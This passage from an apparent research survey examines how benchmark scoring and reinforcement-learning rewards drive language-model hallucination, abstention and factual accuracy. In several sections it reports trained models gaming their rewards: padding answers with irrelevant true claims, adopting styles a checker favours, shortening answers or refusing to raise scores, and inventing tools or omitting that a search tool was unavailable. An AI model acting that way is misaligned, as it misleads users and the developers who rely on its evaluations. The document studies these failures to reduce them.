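2. "I don't know" never counts as a correct answer, so it scores 0.
3. The model's best guess has some chance $p$ of being correct, and $p$ is greater than 0.
4. Guessing therefore has an expected score of $p$ and abstaining a score of 0, so abstaining is never the best response.
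5. Developers use such scores to choose their data, training methods and models.
6. Development therefore favours models that guess.

Step 4 follows logically from the first three. Step 3 holds whenever the number of plausible answers is finite and the grader accepts at least one of them, because the answers' chances of being correct then add up to at least 1. The size of $p$ doesn't matter. A randomly guessed birthday is right only about once in 365 attempts, but that is still a better chance than giving no answer.

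Steps 1 and 5 are claims about what developers do. To check step 1, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards. Only WildBench, which has a language model grade responses to real users' requests, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even there, an unhelpful response is meant to score 3 or 4 out of 10, while a fair response with factual errors is meant to score 5 or 6.

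Two OpenAI models show how much the score can hide. The figures are for SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| Abstained | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Accuracy among answered questions | 21% | 43% |
| Right when told to make a best guess | 20.2% | 21.8% |

o4-mini is the better model by accuracy, but it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. The last row approximates forced accuracy and shows that GPT-5-mini has at least as much knowledge as o4-mini.

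The argument applies even more directly when the score is also the training reward. Vempala (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the same work, says that post-training penalises "I don't know" as much as an error, and so destroys calibration. But the reward doesn't increase errors on the training questions themselves. As the example with rewards (1, 0, 0) showed, the optimal policy makes wrong answers and abstentions rarer by the same factor. The danger is that a policy that has learned that only answering is ever rewarded may also answer other questions when it has no chance of being right.

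### Objections to the argument

Accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that any model could find. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a blog post about the paper, makes this point in response to the claim that hallucinations will disappear as models become more accurate. Better knowledge still removes many errors, though, and recent benchmark results suggest that it has removed a lot of them.

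The bound on pretraining errors applies only while the model still imitates its training text, so it does not make hallucination inevitable. A model that answered everything with "I don't know" would make no errors but would be badly calibrated in the sense of δ. Later training can therefore bring the error rate below the bound by making the model abstain where the training text would have stated a fact.

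Tests that penalise errors already exist, but Kalai and colleagues argue that one good test has little influence when many others reward guessing. They illustrate this with a simple way to reduce errors, in which a model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. For GPT-5 on SimpleQA, this raised the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones from 5 to 28 points. It also lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The pattern was the same for Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

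Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is large. With the rule stated, the two-sample method improved all four models' scores under every rule tested. When errors carried no penalty, the method picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. When a wrong answer lost three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the method, which is worse than never answering. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state such a rule, and that sorting responses into right, wrong and abstained ignores hedged answers such as "I would guess".

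A further objection is that an incentive may not change what developers or models do. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its abstentions lowered its accuracy, so developers can resist the pressure in step 5. Step 4 describes the best response for a model that maximises its score, but real training may fall well short of producing such a model. Measuring how verifiable rewards affect abstention requires testing the same model before and after training.

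### Refusing unanswerable mathematics problems

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, all with known answers. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but the models never received a reward for doing so.

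To test abstention, the researchers built a dataset called SUM. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to make problems unsolvable, usually in ways that are hard to spot. In one problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the solver must find the missing number from the average of the rest. The altered version no longer says the list starts at 1. A conventionally trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. Other alterations made a condition vague or contradictory, or removed the question.

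After conventional training, the models almost never abstained. Refusal rates fell for every model on every unanswerable dataset. On UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems written by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate fell from 30% to 8%. Most models were already unreliable at abstaining before this training, with only modest refusal rates.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. The reward for an answerable problem was still 1 for the correct answer and 0 for anything else, but for an unanswerable one it was 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for any other answer. The table shows percentages after training, first without and then with the unanswerable problems. SelfAware contains factual questions that have no answer, such as where all aliens are located. The last row averages five sets of answerable mathematics problems.

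| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, UMWP | 1 → 81 | 8 → 85 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 79 |
| Refusals, SUM | 1 → 73 | 2 → 90 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 75 |
| Refusals, SelfAware | 1 → 94 | 9 → 99 | 16 → 35 | 1 → 70 |
| Accuracy, answerable problems | 52.8 → 50.0 | 53.4 → 49.8 | 49.4 → 47.2 | 33.8 → 31.8 |

The three larger models learned to refuse most unanswerable problems and lost 2 to 4 points of accuracy, though part of this loss may be noise. The small mathematics model hardly learned to refuse, yet its accuracy on the 40 problems of the AMC 2023 competition fell from 57% to 47%.

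The right proportion of unanswerable problems depends on the model. Replacing 1% of the problems with unanswerable ones had little effect on any model. At 30%, the small model refused about 90% of unanswerable problems and kept its accuracy on answerable ones. At 50%, average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama, but stayed at around 50% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

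The SelfAware results are weak evidence for Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. All the SelfAware questions used were unanswerable, and all the answerable test questions were mathematical. A model that refused every factual question would therefore have scored 100% on SelfAware and lost nothing elsewhere. The refusal rate also counts only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the answer box, so a model that explained what was missing but omitted the phrase would count as hallucinating.

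The training data also has faults. The researchers checked 300 altered problems by hand and judged 87% of the alterations correct, so some of the training rewarded unjustified refusals. Despite these faults, the study clearly shows that the same kind of training that nearly eliminated abstention brought it back once abstaining earned a reward on some of the problems.

### Calling tools that don't exist

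An agent can also guess by making up a tool. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote requests that each needed one of 296 tools, such as one that looks up the current time in a village. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The model was supposed to say that it lacked the necessary tool. Another language model judged whether the response invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

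The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to reason and then call tools. They also trained a version without the written reasoning, using the same data, reward and settings. Afterwards they tried to repair the reasoning model by instructing it not to use tools that the prompt didn't provide, and separately by training it with DPO. In the DPO data, the preferred responses admitted that a tool was missing instead of inventing one, and used an available tool instead of refusing.

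| | Hallucinated, no tools | Hallucinated, irrelevant tool | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| … plus instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| … plus DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Training doubled the reward but also made the model hallucinate tools in almost every case. Its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell only slightly, from 62.4 to 59.8, and its score on a test of using tools over several turns rose from 13.6 to 23.5. Based on an ordinary evaluation, the agent would therefore have seemed to improve.

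Training only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with no tools, also made both kinds of hallucination steadily more common, so practice at calling tools can't be the only cause. This training changed the model's internal representations of tool requests much more than those of mathematics problems, but the comparison doesn't show that these changes caused the hallucinations.

Yin and colleagues attribute most of the increase to reasoning because the version trained without it changed little. But that version also learned much less. Its reward rose by 0.06, compared with 0.23 with reasoning, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of successful training. They also prompted reasoning models in the irrelevant-tool test to think and then call a function, which encourages the error that the test counts.

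The evidence from other models is mixed. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning invented tools in 74.3% of cases where none were available, compared with 34.8% for the standard version. Turning on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode raised its rate in such cases only from 4.1% to 5.4%, a difference of four requests. When the model was given an irrelevant tool, the rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8%. Qwen3-8B's low rates with no tools available show that a model can reason without routinely inventing tools.

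Of the two attempted repairs, the instruction had almost no effect, and DPO removed a little over 60% of the increase in hallucination but also about half of the gain in reward. The researchers call this loss unavoidable, but two attempts aren't enough to establish that. They didn't try including requests with missing tools in the reinforcement learning itself. Shi and colleagues did the equivalent with unanswerable problems and lost only a few points of accuracy.

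### Released models

Hallucination rates for released models show how reliable current systems are, but they don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Each new model also has different pretraining data and often a different size and more time to reason. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together.

Concern about reasoning models grew in April 2025, when OpenAI published its system card for o3 and o4-mini. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, o3 hallucinated on 33% of questions and o4-mini on 48%, compared with 16% for the older reasoning model o1. Because o3 answered more often than o1, it also gave more correct answers, 59% against 47%.

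The most useful current comparison is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining counts as zero. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, whereas the error rate divides by all questions. A model that gets 90% right and 10% wrong has an error rate of 10% and a hallucination rate of 100%.

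When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, the leading models had net scores only slightly above zero. Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first in April 2026, with 33, and GPT-6 Astra first in September, with 44, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 67. The latest rise is probably larger than it looks, because the current version of the benchmark leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores.

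The table shows how some of these models got their scores. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article on the benchmark's earlier results. The error rates, and the hallucination rates of the last three models, follow from the net scores and accuracies.

| | Net score | Accuracy | Error rate | Hallucination rate |
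|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 13 | 54% | 41% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 43% | 33% | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 67 | 79% | 12% | 57% |

Errors have become much rarer, mostly because the models have more knowledge. Claude Fable 5.2 is wrong on 12% of questions. But when it doesn't get a question right, it still gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer more than half the time, about as often as Claude Opus 4.5 did.

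By contrast, two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have hallucination rates of 4%, so they almost always abstain or give a partial answer when they can't give a correct one. Neither has one of the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so each answered at most about 65% of the questions correctly. A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. In September, the lowest rate on the benchmark was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. But Gemini 4's results show that a leading developer can largely stop its models from guessing.

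Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory. The newer model gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at low reasoning settings, and was less likely to repeat the reported error. These conversations are unusually difficult, so the results don't show how often Astra is wrong in ordinary use. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers who say the card doesn't always explain its evaluations properly and give the hallucination test as one example.

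The card also includes a test much like the one in *The Reasoning Trap*. OpenAI gave the models tasks that would normally need a web search, with the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final message didn't mention that the tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol left this out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

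## Rewards for factual accuracy in long answers

An answer key works for questions with one short answer, but not for a biography or a medical explanation, which can contain dozens of statements, some true and some false, and can be written well in many ways. To use reinforcement learning on such answers, developers have a program check the statements against documents and turn the result into a reward. This can cut the share of false statements by a third or more. However, part of the reduction often comes from the model writing less, and some rewards lead it to add true statements that the user didn't ask for.

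### Checking an answer claim by claim

The usual method for measuring the factual accuracy of a long answer has three steps. A language model splits the answer into claims that each contain one piece of information, a search finds documents relevant to each claim, and a language model decides whether the documents support it. The sentence "Ada Lovelace, born in London in 1815, worked with Charles Babbage" contains three claims, one each about her birthplace, her birth year and her work with Babbage. If the documents support $S$ of an answer's $T$ claims, its factual precision is $S/T$. The hallucination rate for long answers is usually defined as $1 - S/T$.

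*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) traces how these checkers developed. FActScore (2023) extracts claims in a way that suits only biographies. SAFE (2024) covers other subjects, rewrites vague references such as "he" and removes claims irrelevant to the question. VeriScore's developers argued that this last step removed too many checkable claims. VeriScore (2024) extracts only verifiable claims and checks them against web search results, but it doesn't test whether they are relevant.

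Precision doesn't measure how much an answer covers, so VeriScore also has a recall measure, $\min(1,S/K)$, where $S$ is the number of supported claims in the answer and $K$ is the median number of claims in answers to that set of questions. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and this recall. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, consider $K$ too arbitrary and simply report $S$.

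The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer, which is too slow to score thousands of rollouts. Chen and colleagues reduced this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel.

### What different scoring rules encourage

Suppose a policy could make 30 claims about a little-known scientist. Ten are each 95% likely to be true, ten are 70% likely and ten are 40% likely, independently of one another. The table shows how five possible answers would score. F1 uses the average number of true claims and $K=20$.

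| Answer | True claims | Share true | F1@20 | Chance of no false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 claims | 20.5 | 68% | 0.81 | 0.0002% |
| The 20 most certain | 16.5 | 83% | 0.83 | 1.7% |
| The 10 most certain | 9.5 | 95% | 0.63 | 60% |
| One trivial truth | 1 | 100% | 0.10 | 100% |
| All 30, plus 30 true but irrelevant | 50.5 | 84% | 0.91 | 0.0002% |

If the reward is the share of claims that are true, an answer can get the highest score by stating one trivial truth, such as that the scientist was a person. F1 prevents this because it also rewards recall, but it can give the highest score to a padded answer. A reward given only when every claim is true never favours padding, because adding a claim can't raise the chance that they are all true. But it favours short answers even more strongly than rewarding the share of true claims does.

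A reward can instead give points for each claim. In Kang and colleagues' example, a true claim earns 2 points and a false one loses 3, so including a claim raises the expected reward if the claim is more than 60% likely to be true. The policy would keep the 20 most certain claims, which seems sensible, but it would also earn 60 points from the irrelevant claims.

Policies do learn to pad their answers. In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, added that few details were available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, likewise warns that penalising the hallucination rate encourages reward hacking in long answers. The report describes a reward that groups claims with the same meaning and checks one from each group, so repeating a safe claim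 earns no extra reward.

### Early training methods

The first methods checked claims to prepare a fixed dataset. According to Amatya and colleagues, Tian and colleagues scored a model's responses with FActScore in 2023, paired better responses with worse ones and trained on the pairs with DPO. FLAME, from 2024, extended this approach to general instructions. It used the model's own answers as supervised examples for factual requests, because training on facts a model doesn't know can teach it to invent others. In the DPO stage, it ranked answers to factual requests by precision and other answers by how well they followed the instruction.

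In *On-Policy Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, Wen, Lu and colleagues (2024) moved the checks into the training loop. In their method, RLFH, a language model labels each claim on a scale from correct to wrong and rates how informative it is. The reward for a claim is applied at the token where the claim ends, so the update can discourage a false claim without equally discouraging the true ones around it. Each sentence also receives a reward for being informative, which is meant to prevent refusals and very short answers.

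The researchers trained Vicuna 7B with PPO on questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. Its FActScore on biographies, which were not in the training data, rose from 34.7% to 47.4%, compared with 45.7% for Tian and colleagues' method. False claims per biography fell from 27.7 to 19.2, and true claims rose from 15.7 to 18.1. But the model answered 69% of biography requests, down from 83%. The researchers think the true refusal rate is lower than this suggests, because the scoring program counted some hedged answers as refusals.

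On HotpotQA, a model trained with a reward for each claim scored 65.5%, while one trained with a single reward for the whole response scored 63.9%. The model rewarded for each claim answered only 65% of the questions, compared with 87% for the other, so it may have gained precision by skipping harder questions.

### Rewarding detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues designed a reward to prevent both short answers and padding:

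$$R=\frac{S}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+S)+\mu W$$

The first term is close to precision, the second rewards detail, and $W$ is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 otherwise. Adding 1 to $T$ avoids division by zero, but it also makes the reward favour more claims at the same precision even when λ is zero, as Amatya and colleagues note. One true claim earns 0.5 from the first term, while 50 true claims earn 0.98.

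The researchers first used 3,000 prompts to teach Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to reason before answering, then trained it with GRPO on 4,000 more. They tested it on six sets of questions that call for long answers. The table gives averages. For the last column, GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
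| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model trained for precision and detail has the best precision and more supported claims than most of the others, but the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues found that it had added true but less relevant general statements. A developer who measured only precision and the number of supported claims would have chosen this model. The researchers chose the version whose reward included a relevance term but no separate term for detail.

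A model trained with DPO reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but its win rate was 37.8%. The DPO pairs were chosen for precision without any test of relevance, and reinforcement learning with the precision reward alone also had a win rate below 50%. The low win rate therefore doesn't show that DPO is worse than reinforcement learning.

The study used VeriScore for both the training reward and the final scores, although a different language model did the checking in each. There was no human evaluation, so part of the gain may come from the model learning to score well on VeriScore without becoming more accurate.

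### Binary retrieval-augmented reward

The method in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR), gives an answer a reward of 1 if nothing in it contradicts the retrieved pages and 0 otherwise, without counting claims.

The training prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and GPT-4.1 selected those that called for verifiable facts. The researchers saved up to ten web pages for each prompt and discarded prompts with fewer than three reliable ones. During training, a search picked eight passages from the saved pages, and Qwen3 32B compared the whole answer with them. The researchers instructed it to ignore missing information and accept claims that the passages didn't mention. Saving the pages in advance made the check faster by avoiding web searches during training.

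The researchers trained Qwen3 8B and 4B and compared the reward with four alternatives. Two were supervised finetuning and DPO, both on answers with high VeriScore results. The other two used reinforcement learning, one with VeriScore as the reward and one with a language model's judgement of general quality. In the table, the long-answer columns give the average hallucination rate on biographies and on questions about other, often obscure, subjects. The short-answer columns give the average error rate on PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying fame, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The capability columns give the average score on ten benchmarks.

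| Training | Long, 8B | Short, 8B | Capability, 8B | Long, 4B | Short, 4B | Capability, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 61.6 | 66.2% | 68.7% | 58.7 |
| Supervised | 60.9% | 60.2% | 61.2 | 63.8% | 69.2% | 57.4 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 61.2 | 58.7% | 68.5% | 58.1 |
| General-quality judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 60.6 | 68.1% | 67.2% | 56.7 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 59.6 | 46.9% | 62.2% | 57.5 |
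| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 62.2 | 37.7% | 41.9% | 58.2 |

Binary RAR reduced errors the most in every comparison. On long answers from the 8B model, its lead over VeriScore was only about 3 points, and the two rewards differed more in answer quality. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares responses to general requests, the 8B model's score fell from 54.7 to 42.2 with VeriScore but only to 53.9 with Binary RAR. AlpacaEval and the similar Arena-Hard account for more than 80% of VeriScore's loss in average capability. Mathematics and coding scores changed little with either reward.

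Rewarding general quality made long answers less accurate. Correcting the factual error in one sample response raised the judge's score by only 0.1, which suggests that the score depended more on detail than on accuracy.

Training with Binary RAR reduced the 8B model's claims per biography from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The reduction came almost entirely from false or unsupported claims, which fell from about 21 to about 5.

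For short questions, the reward also treated an expression of uncertainty as free of errors. The 8B model learned to abstain on 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. Of the PopQA questions it answered, it got 40.2% right, up from 22.3% before training. On GPQA, that share rose from 49.4% to 60.9%. When forced to answer, the model was slightly more accurate than before on both, at 20.6% and 48.8%, so it had not lost the knowledge.

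The first version of the abstract, from October 2025, gives the reduction in wrong answers as 44.4% on PopQA and 21.7% on GPQA, but these figures are percentage points. The error rate fell from 71.2% to 26.8% on PopQA and from 50.0% to 28.3% on GPQA, which are relative reductions of 62% and 43%.

The comparison with VeriScore needs some caution because training with that reward ran for 1,000 steps, while the other reinforcement learning runs typically had 2,000. The researchers stopped it early to limit the damage on the utility benchmarks, so those benchmarks are not an independent test of that run. More training might have reduced its errors further but would probably have made its answers worse.

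### Which parts of Binary RAR matter

With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.001, the model learned to give short, uninformative answers, which had few errors but lowered its AlpacaEval win rate. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this.

The researchers also tried three other forms of the reward:

- They turned VeriScore into a two-valued reward, with 1 for answers above a threshold of 0.5. Answers still became less useful, so having two values isn't enough.
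- They rewarded the share of claims that the documents didn't contradict. The policy learned to make true but less relevant claims, so looking only for contradictions isn't enough either.
- They had the same checking model rate factual accuracy from 0 to 10. The policy learned to write in styles that the checker preferred.

Binary RAR's advantage therefore seems to come from combining a check for contradictions with a strict pass or fail for the whole answer. None of the three alternatives tests a less strict pass mark, such as one that allows one contradiction but not two.

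A strict reward gives zero to any answer containing an error, so a long answer with one false claim scores the same as one that is entirely false. If each claim is 95% likely to be correct, 79% of 30-claim answers will contain at least one error and earn zero.

On difficult subjects, the policy may learn nothing, because all the group advantages are zero when all eight rollouts for a prompt contain an error. This happens about 14% of the time at 95% accuracy per claim, and 99% of the time at 80% accuracy. *SEVA* (2026), a study of a fact-checking agent, describes the same problem for any task in which an output must get several parts right. Binary RAR partly avoids it because claims that the documents don't mention can pass. But the policy can then invent a detail about an obscure person and still get the full reward if no retrieved page contradicts it.

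In theory, a two-valued reward keeps the reference model's proportions among error-free answers, but it doesn't preserve answer length. Suppose the reference model writes 10 claims half the time and 30 claims the other half, with 95% accuracy per claim. About 60% of the short answers and 21% of the long ones are error-free, so a policy that produced only error-free answers, in their original proportions, would write short answers 74% of the time instead of 50%.

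Mistakes by the checker add to this effect. If it wrongly rejected 2% of true claims, a fully correct 10-claim answer would pass 82% of the time and a fully correct 30-claim answer only 55%. Training would then reward the policy for shortening even correct answers.

### When shorter answers lose true content

Binary RAR removed few true claims from biographies, but most of the claims in the original model's biographies were false. Shortening is more likely to remove true claims when a model is already mostly right. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from both situations.

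The researchers trained Qwen3 4B and MiMo 7B, a reasoning model from Xiaomi, on a mixture of short and long questions. Some long questions came with a document to answer from, while for others only the checker had the documents. A long answer earned a reward of 1 if the documents supported every claim and 0 otherwise. It lost up to 0.2 for faulty formatting and up to 0.2 for containing little information. They used no KL penalty.

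The table shows the results for Qwen3 4B. FACTS Grounding tests whether answers agree with a supplied document. FActScore here refers to the benchmark's biography questions, and LongFact covers many subjects. The last column is the number of claims multiplied by the share that are true.

| Test | Answers with no false claim | Share of claims true | Claims per answer | True claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
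| FACTS Grounding | 47.1% → 79.4% | 83.6% → 93.1% | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| FActScore | 5.0% → 44.2% | 28.7% → 75.7% | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| LongFact | 38.0% → 73.0% | 89.9% → 97.3% | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 |

The number of true claims rose on biographies, where most of the original claims were false. On the other two tests, where the model was already mostly right, answers lost about 45% of their true content on FACTS Grounding and 30% on LongFact. The first column also overstates the improvement, because an answer with no claims counts as accurate. In a manual check, the trained Qwen models refused about 30% of the biography questions.

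The penalty for thin answers was probably too small. A thin answer that is certain to be correct earns 0.8, while a detailed one earns 1 if every claim is right and 0 if any is wrong. The detailed answer is worth attempting only if it has more than an 80% chance of containing no errors. With 30 claims, each must be more than 99% likely to be correct.

Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to encourage detail. Rewarding answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's didn't meaningfully increase the number of claims. Rewarding the number of claims relative to the original answer increased it, but gave the lowest accuracy of the methods tested. They also replaced the all-or-nothing reward with the share of supported claims, which slightly improved accuracy per claim. This suggests that strictness contributes little by itself, at least without a KL penalty.

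The same training reduced errors on short questions. For Qwen3 4B, the error rate on TriviaQA fell from 65.9% to 28.9%, and accuracy rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. On the harder SimpleQA, the error rate fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, but accuracy also fell, from 2.7% to 1.8%, so nearly all of the reduction in errors came from the model abstaining more often. Mathematics scores rose considerably for MiMo and stayed level or fell slightly for Qwen.

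### Rewarding the content an answer should include

A later study, *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), tests the all-or-nothing rule more directly. It gave each question a checklist of required and optional points. Two language models drafted the checklists and a third merged them. The coverage score $C$, between 0 and 1, depends mainly on the required points. Optional points count only if the answer includes all the required ones. Unlike a count of claims, $C$ gives no credit for irrelevant facts.

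The researchers trained models with GRPO and varied only the reward. Their combined reward was $0.5G+0.4C+0.1W$, where $G$ is 1 if every factual sentence has support and $W$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's. An answer with one unsupported sentence can therefore receive up to half the maximum reward. The table gives the results for Qwen3 4B. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's creative writing to a fixed comparison model's.

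| Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage | Factual sentences | Creative writing wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Support only, all or nothing | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Support, detail and relevance | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 | 20.6% |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 37.6% |
| Support, coverage and relevance | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 29.2% |

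The all-or-nothing reward nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers covered less of what the questions asked for. The model also got worse at creative writing, which the reward wasn't meant to affect. Rewarding coverage alone had the opposite effect. The combined reward improved on the original model in every column, but it lost most of the gain in fully supported answers.

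The tradeoff was milder for a second model, an 8B Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The combined reward raised its share of fully supported answers from 20.6% to 38.2% and its coverage from 36.4% to 46.1%. With the all-or-nothing reward, 51.2% of its answers were fully supported, but coverage fell to 16.3%.

Differences between the two rewards may help explain why these results seem to conflict with Binary RAR's almost unchanged chat scores. Wang and colleagues' check fails an answer for any unsupported sentence, whereas Binary RAR fails it only for a contradiction. Training with the stricter rule more strongly favors leaving out anything unusual. The Binary RAR researchers also chose a β that kept answers informative. No experiment has yet varied the failure rule and β separately, so we can't tell which matters more.

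### Testing the methods on one model

Most of these studies use their own models, questions and judges. Amatya and colleagues reproduced five methods, including FLAME and Chen and colleagues' three-part reward, on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and tested them all on the same two sets of long answers and two sets of short ones. No method was significantly better than the original model on any of the four sets, with two exceptions on the long answers.

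A separate attempt to repeat FLAME's experiment reproduced its improvement in accuracy. FLAME's biographies scored 54.2% on FActScore, above the published 47.9%. However, judges preferred its answers to those of ordinary finetuning only 37.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% in the original paper, so the results did not support the claim that FLAME improves accuracy without reducing helpfulness.

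The test of Chen and colleagues' method is less informative, because the reproduction ran for only a tenth of the published number of steps. In the method's original setup, precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. On the common benchmark, 36% of the trained model's biographies contained claims that were supported but irrelevant to the question, even though the reward included a relevance term.

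Amatya and colleagues found a similar weakness in the evaluation. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that gave long answers. Changing the source of evidence, the value of $K$ or the judge moved the scores more than any training method did. A difference of a few points between two papers is therefore weak evidence of which reward is better. Binary RAR was not one of the five methods. Its 24-point reduction on long answers is much larger than their gains in this study, but its scores also come from a metric that doesn't check relevance.

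## Rewards that let a model say "I don't know"

For short questions, developers can remove the incentive to guess by giving a wrong answer a lower reward than "I don't know". In the main experiments, this cut errors, often by more than half. However, the model also withholds some answers it would have got right. The number withheld depends largely on the penalty for a wrong answer, which developers have to choose before training starts.

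### When answering pays

The reward has three values:

$$r=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{correct answer}\\ 0 & \text{"I don't know"}\\ -\lambda & \text{wrong answer}\end{cases}$$

The penalty λ is the number of right answers that one wrong answer cancels out. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, its expected reward is $p-\lambda(1-p)$. Abstaining always earns 0, so answering pays when

$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

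The threshold is 50% for λ = 1, 80% for λ = 4 and 90% for λ = 9. With λ = 0, the reward depends only on correctness, so any guess is worth making.

Developers can also change the reward for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns $a$ instead of 0, the threshold becomes $(\lambda+a)/(1+\lambda)$. A penalty of 1 with an abstention reward of 0.6 gives the same 80% threshold as a penalty of 4 with no abstention reward.

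GRPO estimates $p$ from the rollouts, so nobody has to supply it. In the earlier group of 16, with 2 correct answers, 6 wrong ones and 8 abstentions, setting λ = 1 gives the correct answers an advantage of +1.89, the wrong answers −1.13 and the abstentions +0.38. The abstentions had an advantage of −0.38 under the correctness-only reward, so the update now makes "I don't know" more likely instead of less. In general, abstentions have a positive advantage exactly when the share of correct answers among the answered rollouts is below λ/(1+λ).

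On a training question, the model can earn more reward by learning the answer than by abstaining. The threshold matters most on new questions, where the model has to estimate its chance of being right from its results on similar questions.

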